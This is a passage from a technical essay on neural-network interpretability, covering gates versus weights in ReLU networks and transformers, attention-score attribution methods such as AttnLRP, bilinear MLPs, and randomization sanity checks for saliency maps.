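- **Learned gates** came from an ordinary ReLU network that had already learned the task, and also stayed fixed.
- **Jointly trained gates** changed during training along with the weight network.

The table gives the percentage of test images that each version classified correctly. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, so random guessing would score 10%. SGD and Adam are two training algorithms, and pooling here means averaging each feature over the whole image before the final layers.

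| Network and training algorithm | Random gates | Jointly trained gates | Learned gates | Ordinary ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, Adam | 96.02 | 98.22 | 97.82 | 98.14 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional without pooling, SGD | 58.92 | 63.21 | 63.06 | 67.02 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional without pooling, Adam | 64.86 | 69.45 | 71.40 | 72.43 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with pooling, Adam | 67.09 | 77.12 | 79.68 | 80.32 |

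In the last row, the ordinary network beats random gates by 13.2 percentage points, and learned gates recover 12.6 of those points even though the weights are trained from scratch. Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that the gates store almost all the useful information in a trained network. They also took gates from an ordinary network at six stages of its training. Accuracy rose steadily from 72% with the earliest gates to 79.43% with the latest.

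The other rows support a weaker conclusion. Without pooling, learned gates recover about half of the gap under SGD and 86% under Adam. Random gates also do surprisingly well, reaching 67% on CIFAR-10, far above chance, with only the weights trained. In 2019, Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz tested the opposite hypothesis, that ReLU networks succeed mainly because training adjusts their linear weights. They used networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, and an ordinary ReLU network only slightly outperformed one with separate gates. The MNIST row above fits that result, with a gap of only about two points, so part of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task.

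The design also limits what the experiment can show about the weights. Because the weight network always trained on the labels, a high score means that the original weights were replaceable once the gates were known, not that they contributed nothing. Lakshminarayanan and Singh did not run the reverse experiment, which would keep the learned weights and start the gates again from scratch.

### Weights that never receive the image

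Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022) later went further in *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*, giving the image only to the gating network. The weight network always received a vector of ones. In some runs they also shuffled the gates between layers, so that the gates computed by the first layer might control the third layer of the weight network. They shuffled the gates before training the weight network, so its weights could adapt to the new order.

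The results below use gates from a network that had already learned the task. For the two smaller networks, the shuffled scores are averages over all 23 possible reorderings of the four layers. VGG-16 and ResNet-110 are larger, standard image classifiers whose layers differ in width, so the team instead reversed the gate order within each block of equally wide layers.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary network | Image to both networks | Constant input | Constant input, shuffled gates |
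|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Four-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 93.5 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 93.9 | 93.5 |

When the gating and weight networks trained together from scratch, accuracy was up to about three points lower than the ordinary network's. The constant input and the shuffling caused almost no further loss.

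Lakshminarayanan and colleagues explain the result with a theorem about very wide networks. When the gates are fixed, training the weights of such a network amounts to classifying a new image by its similarity to the training images. The similarity of two images is the dot product of their pixels multiplied by the number of paths that both images activate. In a fully connected network with two hidden layers, two images that share 60 active units in the first layer and 50 in the second share 60 × 50 = 3,000 active paths from each pixel. Swapping the layers doesn't change this number. A constant input removes the pixels' dot product from the formula, but the number of shared paths still measures how alike two images are.

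The relocation objection applies most clearly to a network with a constant input. Freezing the network's gates gives a matrix that reproduces the output exactly, but this matrix multiplies a vector of ones. That vector is the same for a photograph of a truck and a photograph of a cat, so every difference between the two outputs comes from the gates. An attribution based on the frozen map would divide the score for "truck" among inputs that contain no information about the picture.

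In an ordinary network, the same weights produce both the gates and the signal that the gates multiply, so a researcher can't discard one and keep the other. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for interpretations in the gating network and ignore the weight network, which goes too far for ordinary networks. Their experiment shows that a network can carry all its information about the image in its gates, but an ordinary network may also use the signal.

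Lorik, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, compared giving a network a constant input with removing its gates. Their gating network is linear, so each gate depends only on which side of a flat boundary the image falls. On CIFAR-10, a five-layer network with these gates scored 73.2%, slightly above the 72.17% of the ordinary ReLU network. It scored 72.2% when the gates still received the image but the rest of the network received a constant. A purely linear network, in which every gate is always 1, scored only 40.79%. High accuracy therefore required gates that vary with the image, but did not require the image as the signal passing through them.

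### Gates chosen before training

A network can need input-dependent gates without learning them. *Gated Linear Networks* (Veness, Lattimore and colleagues, 2019) describes a network in which training changes the weights but never the gates. Each neuron has several sets of weights and a few flat boundaries placed at random in the input space. Which side of each boundary the input falls on determines which set the neuron uses. With four boundaries, there are 2⁴ = 16 sets.

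Every neuron in this network predicts the probability of the correct answer. It converts the previous layer's probabilities p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), takes their weighted sum, and converts the result back into a probability with the sigmoid. The next layer immediately undoes the sigmoid, so the whole network reduces to

log-odds of the output = W_L(z) … W₁(z) · (log-odds of the first layer's inputs)

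where z is the input that selects the weights. Apart from the conversions at the two ends, this is a frozen map: a product of matrices that depend on the input only through the gates.

Ten such networks, one for each digit, together reached 98% accuracy on MNIST after seeing each training image once. Veness and colleagues also trained their networks on images with random labels, and the networks memorized about as many as a conventional network with a similar number of weights. They propose using the combined matrix directly as a saliency map, and in their MNIST examples the shape of the digit is clearly visible.

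The relocation objection is much weaker here. The matrix still depends on the input, so a map frozen for one image can be wrong for one across a boundary. But the rule for selecting the matrix is simple and known before training, and everything the network learned is in the matrices. Anyone with the boundaries and the weights can work out which matrix applies to any image and why.

These results don't contradict the CIFAR-10 experiments, because the gates work differently in the two designs. A ReLU gate can only switch a unit's single set of weights on or off, whereas a gate in Veness and colleagues' design can choose among 16 sets, so the weights can learn more varied responses to different kinds of input. The classification tests are also easier than CIFAR-10. Random ReLU gates already reach 96% on MNIST, and the other benchmarks are small tabular datasets, so it's unclear whether random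 gates would be enough for photographs.

In *Globally Gated Deep Linear Networks*, Li and Sompolinsky calculated how much fixed gates increase the number of examples a deep linear network can fit. All the units in a layer share the same M gates, and training changes only the linear weights. If the layers are wide enough, a network with N₀ inputs and L hidden layers can fit N₀ × C(M + L − 1, L) random examples exactly, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 100 inputs and two hidden layers, it can fit 100 examples with one gate and 5,500 with ten. With many gates, these networks behave much like ordinary ReLU networks. Li and Sompolinsky still found it useful to learn the gates from unlabelled data first.

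### Separating gates from weights in transformers

A similar experiment is possible in transformers because only attention moves information between tokens. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, tested how much a new model could gain from another model's attention weights. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. In the main experiment, the teacher was a large vision transformer that had learned to fill in missing patches. The student had the same architecture. For each image, it used the teacher's attention weights in all 24 layers and learned everything else from scratch.

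On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, a model trained from scratch scored 83.0%, and one fine-tuned from all the teacher's weights scored 85.7%. The student with copied attention scored 85.1%, closing 78% of that gap. A second student, which learned to imitate the teacher's attention and then ran without the teacher, also scored 85.7%. Averaging this second student with the fine-tuned model raised accuracy to 86.3%, and the features the students learned differed considerably from the teacher's, so it had not simply become a copy of the teacher.

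Li and colleagues also tested the values, the other half of attention, which the 2020 experiments had not tested. A student that copied the teacher's values but chose its own attention weights scored 84.4%, so the values alone provided about half of the benefit. The two shares, 78% and about half, add up to more than 100%, so the gates and the values must overlap in what they provide and should not be treated as separate amounts that can be added.

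The teacher produces about 10 million attention weights for each image, and in the later layers these weights depend on features that earlier layers computed. Part of the student's gain may come from information about those features in the copied weights. The student also learned its own activation and normalization gates, so the experiment measures the contribution of attention rather than of gates in general.

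The result also doesn't hold for every teacher. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026) applied both methods to 20 teachers from 11 families of models. Students of seven families outperformed a model trained without a teacher, by up to 13.9%. Students of the other four did not, and in the worst case, copying the attention of a DINOv2 model reduced accuracy by 5.1%. For each teacher, whether students benefited did not depend on which method was used. Attention weights that work well with one model's features can evidently hinder a model that has to learn its own.

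The evidence from language models points towards the weights. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) reports that transformers can perform well at language modelling even if the matrices that turn vectors into queries and keys keep their random starting values. The attention weights still vary from text to text, because the model computes them from the tokens as usual. The study found that such models can still form specialized circuits, so these circuits don't require learned query and key matrices.

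Training can still change these models' attention patterns indirectly, because the embeddings and the other layers learn, and they produce the vectors that the random matrices turn into queries and keys. In the bank-balance example, the model could keep a random query matrix and learn a different vector for "Ann", and the lookup might work just as well.

These experiments don't establish how the work is divided in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that Golden studied. No experiment described here separates attention, activation and normalization gates in a language model. Retraining also shows where a network can store what it learns, which may differ from where a particular trained model has stored it. The relocation objection is right that the frozen map leaves something out whenever the gates depend on the input. How much of the model's work is left out has to be measured for each architecture,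 and the results so far range from almost everything in the constant-input classifiers to a simple, known rule in Gated Linear Networks.

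## Whether the gates can be explained too

The frozen map leaves out how the input sets the gates, but a defender of the map can keep it and add an explanation of each gate. This is easy for a single SwiGLU unit. The frozen row multiplies the second coordinate by 1.762. If we add that this multiplier is always the Swish of the first coordinate, the description is correct for every input, including those where the row alone failed. In a deep network, most gates receive signals that have already passed through other gates, so the explanation has to go layer by layer.

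### An expression for each gate

The construction behind the frozen map can stop at any layer. Once every earlier gate has a fixed value, the residual stream at that layer is an exact sum of matrices times token embeddings. A Swish gate depends on a single number z, the dot product of the normalized stream with one row of a weight matrix. That number is therefore

z = a₀·c₀ + a₁·c₁ + … + aₖ·cₖ

where cᵢ is the embedding of token i, and the vector aᵢ collects all the frozen routes from that token to the gate. The gate itself is sigmoid(z), or Swish(z) in a SwiGLU block.

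Each term shows how far one token pushed the gate up or down. Suppose one token contributes 3 and another −1, so that z = 2 and the sigmoid gate is 0.881. The gate would be 0.953 without the second token's contribution and 0.269 without the first's. The frozen map contains the 0.881 but neither contribution.

Attention and normalization need expressions that contain products. The query and key behind an attention score are each a sum over tokens, so the score is a sum over pairs of tokens. The mean square inside RMSNorm is also a sum over pairs.

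These expressions get less reliable with depth because each one depends on the earlier gates staying fixed. If a signal x reaches a later gate through a Swish whose gate we froze at x = 2, the expression gives the later gate's input as 0.881x. When x falls to 1, this gives 0.881, but the real value is 0.731. To correct it, we have to explain the earlier gate too, then the gates before that one, and so on back to the embeddings. By then nothing is frozen, and the expressions together are just the network's own definition, so they are correct for every input but no simpler than the network.

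There are also many of these expressions. Llama 3.2 3B has 8,192 Swish gates per token position in each of its 28 layers, or about 1.8 million for an eight-token prompt. Writing all of their inputs in terms of the embeddings takes about 25 billion coefficients, roughly eight times the number of weights in the model. A usable explanation has to pick out the few gates that matter and describe their inputs in larger units than single embedding entries.

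### Features in place of embedding entries

Anthropic's attribution graphs do this with features, which are directions in the model's activations found by a separately trained network called a transcoder. The transcoder replaces an MLP block and computes the block's output from a small number of active features. Anthropic's researchers freeze the attention weights and normalization factors for a given text, as they explain in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Apart from an activation threshold, the activity of each feature is then the sum of the contributions from earlier features. This makes the recursion readable, with a linear sum and a simple nonlinearity at each step. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) builds a similar graph from transcoders and the value and output matrices of attention. Some exactness is lost because a transcoder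 only approximates the block it replaces, so the graph needs error terms to make up the difference.

The attention weights in these graphs are still frozen, so the graphs don't show why the model attends to particular tokens. Anthropic's own researchers came to regard this as a serious gap. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) reports that it made the graphs useless for many prompts. One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph showed a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but it didn't show why the model attended to that token.

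### Where an attention score comes from

To fill this gap, Kamath and colleagues used the fact that a score is a product of two signals. If the stream at the query's position is a sum of features with activities qₘ and directions uₘ, and the stream at the key's position is a sum of features with activities kₙ and directions vₙ, the score is

Σₘ Σₙ qₘ kₙ (uₘᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K vₙ)

plus similar terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. Each term belongs to one pair of features, and the terms add up exactly to the score. Sorting them by size shows which pairs drew the head's attention to that position.

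In their most revealing example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Tracing the answers back led to features on the word "banana", but the differences between the two prompts' features did not explain the different answers. However, one group of heads carried the information in the yellow case and another in the red case. The expanded scores showed that this happened because the pairing of yellow with banana raised the first group's scores and lowered the second's, while the pairing of red with banana did the opposite.

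Kamath and colleagues then tested this account by strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads, while leaving "yellow" in the question. The first group attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed to "No". A frozen map can't predict this change, because it holds the attention weights constant.

The method explains scores, but the gate that multiplies a value is the softmax weight, which also depends on the scores at every other position. In the bank-balance lookup, suppose a general tendency to attend to numbers added 5 to the scores of both entries. Ann's score would be 9, 5 from this tendency and 4 from the matching name. The tendency would rank first in the sorted list for Ann's entry but would not affect the weights, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge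 that they have to look for the important competing effects by hand.

Other limits come from the rest of the network. In the Aunt Sally example, they had to intervene on 3–10% of the heads to change the prediction, probably because later heads compensated for the altered ones. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. In another example, they couldn't see how the model had recognized the correct answer to a multiple-choice question because that part of the computation was in the error terms. Their calculation also leaves out the effect of word position on the scores. The features they chose for this work make the routes through MLP blocks nonlinear again, so an explanation may be specific to one prompt.

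They also do not expect a head to have the same role in every text. Anthropic has since built an interactive tool for investigating attention heads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compares it to existing tools that show when a feature or neuron is active across a model's data.

### Sharing credit between a gate and its value

Another reply is to treat both factors of a product as variables and divide the output between them, which avoids having to explain each gate separately. The usual framework is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes an output score backwards through the network, one layer at a time.

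When neither factor of a product is held constant, gradient times input counts the product twice, once for each factor. The half-rule corrects this by assigning half the product to each factor. For the SwiGLU unit with inputs 2 and 3 and output 5.285, the Swish branch receives 2.642 and passes all of it to the first coordinate, while the second coordinate receives the other 2.642. Averaging the two exact rows for this unit gives the same division.

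*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives the rule from the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. If both factors start at zero and are restored one at a time, the product stays at zero until the second is restored, so that factor gets all the credit. Each factor therefore gets half the credit when averaged over the two possible orders, and 1/N when there are N factors.

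The derivation doesn't specify what counts as a factor. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Grouping the product as (2 × 3) × 4 gives the inputs 6, 6 and 12, while grouping it as 2 × (3 × 4) gives them 12, 6 and 6. The SwiGLU unit has the same ambiguity because Swish is itself the product of its input and a sigmoid. Splitting the output equally among the three factors would give the first coordinate two thirds of it, or 3.523.

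You et al. also checked whether this matters in practice. They took a small attention network without a softmax, which classified handwritten digits, and multiplied its matrices in two different orders. The outputs were identical, but the two sets of attributions had a correlation of only 0.79.

For attention, Achtibat and colleagues apply the half-rule twice, first between the attention weights and the values, and then between the queries and the keys. They use the derivative of the softmax to get from the weights back to the scores. This derivative is small when one score is much larger than the others. In the bank-balance lookup, their rules assign only 0.35 of the 9.64 output to the query, even though the query determines which balance the head returns. Another 4.11 goes to a constant term, not to any input.

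Even so, their method did well in tests against the method of Ali et al., which holds the attention weights constant. The test replaces the input's tokens or image patches with a neutral value, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and plots how the model's output changes. The better the attribution, the larger the area between the two curves. You et al. ran a similar test on BERT, an older language model. Scores in the table are comparable only within a row.

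| Model and data | Attention held constant | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews (IMDB) | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, next word in Wikipedia | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| ViT-B-16 vision transformer, ImageNet | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| BERT, film-review sentences (SST) | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| BERT, film reviews (IMDB) | 6.75 | 6.36 |

The gap is widest in Llama 2, but attention may not account for all of it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations of Ali and colleagues' method did not apply LRP rules to MLP blocks. Achtibat and colleagues' most striking result is also hard to attribute to attention alone, because it comes from Mixtral 8x7B, which has extra gates that choose between several MLP blocks. When they asked Mixtral questions about a passage, AttnLRP ranked a word from the correct answer highest 96% of the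 time, compared with 50% for constant attention. In Flan-T5-XL, which has ordinary attention layers, the figures were 94% and 91%. The comparison is cleaner in the vision transformer, where both methods used the same noise-reducing rule, and the difference there was small.

A second test by You and colleagues favours constant attention. They removed one token at a time and measured how much BERT's output changed. On the short film-review sentences, these changes had a correlation of 0.52 with the constant-attention scores and only 0.22 with AttnLRP's. On the full reviews the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. AttnLRP did worse on the short sentences even though it includes the attention weights, which also change when a token is removed. This suggests that a poor account of a gate can be less accurate than none. Holding attention constant helped most in the middle and later layers.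 The test covered only one model, and BERT's reactions to missing tokens may be weak evidence of how it processes intact sentences.

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in a fast method for estimating the effects of activation patching. It uses the half-rule for the product in SwiGLU but holds attention weights, normalization factors and activation multipliers constant.

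### Networks with gates that are easy to read

One can also build a model with simple gates instead of explaining the gates of an existing model. A bilinear MLP is a SwiGLU block without the Swish. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) shows that the block's output in any chosen direction equals xᵀQx, where x is the block's input and Q is a symmetric matrix. Q depends only on the weights, so unlike a frozen map, it is the same for every input.

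Like any symmetric matrix, Q has perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, and the output is the sum of the terms λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)². For the product of two coordinates, the decomposition is

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

With inputs 2 and 3, the formula gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. If either input is zero, the two squares cancel, so the output is nonzero only when both inputs are nonzero. The formula treats the two inputs alike, so we do not need to decide which one is the gate.

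Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. One feature became active after negations such as "not" and made positive words more likely. Its matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activated both eigenvectors equally, so their contributions cancelled out, but together with a negation it strongly activated the positive one. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activity. The team selected this example by hand, but in larger models, most features had a correlation above 0.75 with their two-eigenvector approximations when the features were active.

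Bilinear blocks are also practical, performing only slightly worse than SwiGLU. But Q describes only one block at a time. Each further block can double the degree of the polynomial, so six blocks in sequence can reach degree 64. The attention weights and normalization factors are also no easier to read than before. In deep models, the researcher also needs meaningful output directions, which Pearce and colleagues took from sparse autoencoders trained on data.

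*Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function* (Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025) simplified the gates further by using linear gating networks like those Lorik and colleagues had tested on CIFAR-10. Each gate, even in the last layer, has one flat boundary in the input space and doesn't depend on earlier gates. The network therefore has one boundary per hidden unit, and anyone can list them from the weights.

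To test whether these boundaries were meaningful, Banerjee and colleagues generated data and labelled it with a known decision tree. Each of the tree's 15 nodes checks which side of a flat boundary a point is on. They trained a network with 80 gates on 30,000 points in 100 dimensions, then compared the gates' boundaries with the nodes' on a distance scale where 0 means identical and about 1.41 means perpendicular. Before training, the closest gate to each node was at least 1.17 away. After training, every node had a gate within 0.1, and 13 gates were within 0.3 of the first node's boundary.

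This clustering let them rebuild the tree. They trained a network on all the data, found the largest cluster of gate boundaries, and used its centre as the tree's first node. They then split the data at that boundary, trained a new network on each half, and repeated the process. The table gives the percentage of test points classified correctly.

| Input dimensions | Gated network | Extracted tree | Ordinary ReLU network | Best other tree-learning method |
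|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96.1 | 93.1 | 90.6 | 84.9 |
| 100 | 94.3 | 88.2 | 82.3 | 64.7 |
| 500 | 65.1 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 61.3 |

In 20 and 100 dimensions, the gates contained most of the information needed to recover the tree, while the usual methods for learning trees mostly failed. But the tree comes from a series of networks, one for each node, so it does not translate a single trained network. The labels were also generated by a tree. Banerjee and colleagues tested the gated network on 20 real datasets, where it performed about as well as random forests, but they did not report results for trees extracted on those datasets.

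In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) replaced each MLP block in language models with a large pool of linear units, from which a gating network selects a few for each token. Given the selection and its weights, the block is exactly linear. Adding an activation function made the model's predictions worse, so the gates supplied all the nonlinearity these blocks needed. Models with up to four billion parameters performed competitively with standard designs that used the same amount of computation.

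Schug explained the gates by comparing their settings across tokens instead of writing an expression for each gate. In a small model trained on children's stories, he recorded the gate settings for many tokens, then found the ones most similar to the settings for a new token. The settings for "dog" resembled those for other animals, and those for one character's name resembled those for other names. For "wore", even the closest matches were distant and had no apparent connection in meaning. This comparison shows when the model reuses a setting, but not which part of the input caused it.

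### Whether the explanation is still linear

An explanation that includes the gates is valid for more inputs, but it is no longer linear. For the SwiGLU unit, the formula that holds for every input multiplies the Swish of the first coordinate by the second coordinate. A bilinear block has a quadratic formula, and attention weights involve exponentials of products. Banerjee and colleagues' network is an extreme case, because only its gates receive the input. Its output is constant within each region between boundaries, so an explanation of it is a list of regions and their values.

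Each gate's input is an exact sum of contributions, so a defender could answer that the explanation is still linear at every step. This is useful because a sum divides naturally into its terms, whereas dividing a product requires a convention such as the half-rule. But every ordinary neural network computes weighted sums between its nonlinear operations, whatever it has learned, so linearity at each step is as much a property of the architecture as exact reconstruction is.

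Such an explanation can be informative if its description of the gates that matter is short. A few pairs of features accounted for the heads that answered the banana question, and two eigenvectors captured much of the response to "not". Each finding describes something a particular model learned, in a small part of the network. None of these studies gives a comparably short account of all the gates behind a single prediction by a large language model.

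## What randomization tests showed about saliency maps

Every bias-free transformer has an exact frozen map, trained or not, so having one is not evidence that the model has learned anything. A similar problem affects saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that a method identifies as responsible for an image classifier's output. Some of these maps look much the same for a trained network as for one with random weights. Randomization tests detect this by scrambling the network's weights or its training labels and checking whether the map changes.

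### How a map can look right without the model

People tend to judge a saliency map by whether it highlights what they would have looked at themselves, because there is usually no independent record of which pixels the network relied on. If a network labels a photograph "bird", a map that traces the bird's outline therefore looks convincing. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, would trace the same outline without using a network.

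Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the maps from several popular methods were strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector. They then tested whether each method's maps depended on the model and on what it had learned. The table summarizes the results for six of the methods, all of which use the gradient, the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel or internal activation.

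| Method | How it computes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the derivative for each pixel | Passed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the derivative by the pixel's value | Signs changed, shape of the image remained |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradient on a path from a baseline image, then multiplies by the pixel's difference from the baseline | Signs changed, shape of the image remained |
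| Grad-CAM | Weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient, adds the channels and keeps the positive part | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps | Failed |

### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test in two versions. In the cascading version, they replaced the weights of the last layer with random numbers, then those of the layer before it, and so on down to the first. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomized a single layer and kept the trained weights in all the others, which shows whether a map depends on that layer.

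Their main network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomized in 17 steps. They also trained a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They compared the maps from before and after randomization using rank correlation, which measures whether two maps put the pixels in the same order, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps. They also compared the directions of edges. Comparing real maps for 50 ImageNet images with random noise gave average scores that were all within 0.005 of zero, so a high score indicates a real resemblance.

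The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized. The maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM barely changed when the higher layers had random weights, although those layers determine which class the network predicts. Grad-CAM's good result depends on the similarity measure, since by SSIM its maps for Inception v3 changed about as little as those of the two guided methods.

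Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. The resulting saliency maps were virtually indistinguishable from those for a network with completely random weights.

The original results somewhat exaggerate the failure. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) report that a bug in the original code kept the guided maps identical when the early layers were random. In their own version, the maps still didn't change when they randomized the last layer, so the main finding holds.

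### Randomizing the labels

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so that a picture of a 0 might be labeled 7. Networks trained on these labels still reached over 95% accuracy on the training images by memorizing them, but did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels, using the same test images.

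Plain gradient maps changed substantially, and so did maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. Guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations of a network that had learned nothing general about digits.

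### When the input dominates the map

Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave less clear results because both multiply by the input. For example, a row of five pixels from a handwritten digit might have the values (0, 0, 1, 0.8, 0). Multiplying it by the random coefficients (0.5, −1.2, 0.9, −0.4, 0.7) gives (0, 0, 0.9, −0.32, 0). A second random set, (−0.8, 0.3, −0.6, 1.1, −0.2), gives (0, 0, −0.6, 0.88, 0). Both products highlight the third and fourth pixels, where the pen stroke is, because a black background pixel scores zero whatever its coefficient.

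Adebayo and colleagues did the same with ImageNet photographs and pairs of random vectors, and found that the input dominated the product there too. In a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input also satisfies conservation, meaning that its scores add up exactly to the output. Scores with this property can therefore still form a picture that comes mostly from the input.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, computed integrated gradients for an Inception network with and without multiplication by the input. Without it, the structural similarity (SSIM) between the original network's maps and those of randomized networks was about half as high.

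The result for integrated gradients also depends on whether the comparison includes signs. In the example, the third pixel's score goes from 0.9 to −0.6, a change of 1.5 with signs but only 0.3 without them. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the creators of integrated gradients, who showed that the method passes the cascading test when the comparison includes signs.

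### Why random filters find edges

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image, and this alone can produce saliency maps that look like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU at each position, and an output that sums the results. Nine filter positions cover each pixel, and each position multiplies the pixel by a different one of the filter's nine weights. The gradient for the pixel is the sum of the weights from the positions where the ReLU is on.

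In a uniform area, the ReLUs at all nine positions are either on or off together, so every pixel has the same gradient. Where the brightness changes sharply, some are on and others off, so the pixels there get a different gradient and the edge is visible on the map. This doesn't require trained weights, because the pattern comes from the image and the architecture.

### How guided backpropagation rebuilds the image

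*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) traces a further problem with guided backpropagation to the step that distinguishes it from the ordinary gradient. Backpropagation computes the gradient by passing a signal from the output back to the input, blocking it at each ReLU that was off. Guided backpropagation also blocks negative signals at each ReLU.

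Nie and colleagues studied a network with one convolutional layer and one output layer, both with random weights, and proved that the guided map approximately equals the input image if there are enough filters. The argument goes as follows:

1. A filter contributes to the map only at patches where its ReLU is on, which means that its dot product with the patch is positive. The random filters that meet this condition all lean towards the patch but otherwise point in every direction. On average, their sideways components cancel, leaving a vector that points along the patch.
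2. The ordinary gradient multiplies each of these filters by its output weight. Random output weights are as often negative as positive, so the filters largely cancel out and the map looks like noise.
3. Guided backpropagation removes the filters with negative output weights. The remaining ones add up to a scaled copy of the patch.
4. Putting these copies back in their places and adding them up approximately rebuilds the image.

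Choosing another class changes the output weights, but the positive parts of the new weights have the same average, so the map stays nearly the same. The cancellation in the first step needs more filters when the patches are larger. In experiments, 256 filters covering 7 × 7 pixels produced a recognizable cat, while a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, each receiving the whole image, produced noise.

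Trained networks recover only part of the image. The first filters of VGG-16 respond mostly to edges, so smooth patches drop out and the outlines remain, which makes the map look more like an explanation. The layers that combine these features into a decision contribute little to the map. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers and randomized the fully connected ones, the maps hardly changed. They also slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map greatly but left the guided map almost the same.

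The 2025 paper *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* disputes the claim that such maps have nothing to do with the decision. It argues that they represent the input information a network uses, rather than a score for each input, and points out that researchers have successfully used them to detect spurious correlations. On this view, the maps can be useful, but they don't show why the network predicted one class over another.

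### Why later layers can stop mattering

Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in several versions of LRP and related methods. They attribute it to multiplying many matrices that have no negative entries.

Under a common LRP rule, each unit divides its relevance among the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. Each layer therefore multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose every layer has two units and its matrix has rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first output unit, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it on the second. The table shows how the relevance in each explanation changes as it passes back through the network.

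| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |
| 8 | (0.571, 0.429) | (0.571, 0.429) |

After eight layers the two explanations agree to three decimal places. The same thing happens in a real network, where the matrices differ from layer to layer. Every column of the product is a mixture of the columns of the matrix nearest the input, with no negative coefficients. Those columns span a cone, which narrows with each additional matrix. Except in special cases that their theorem excludes, the columns end up pointing in the same direction and the product approaches a matrix of rank one.

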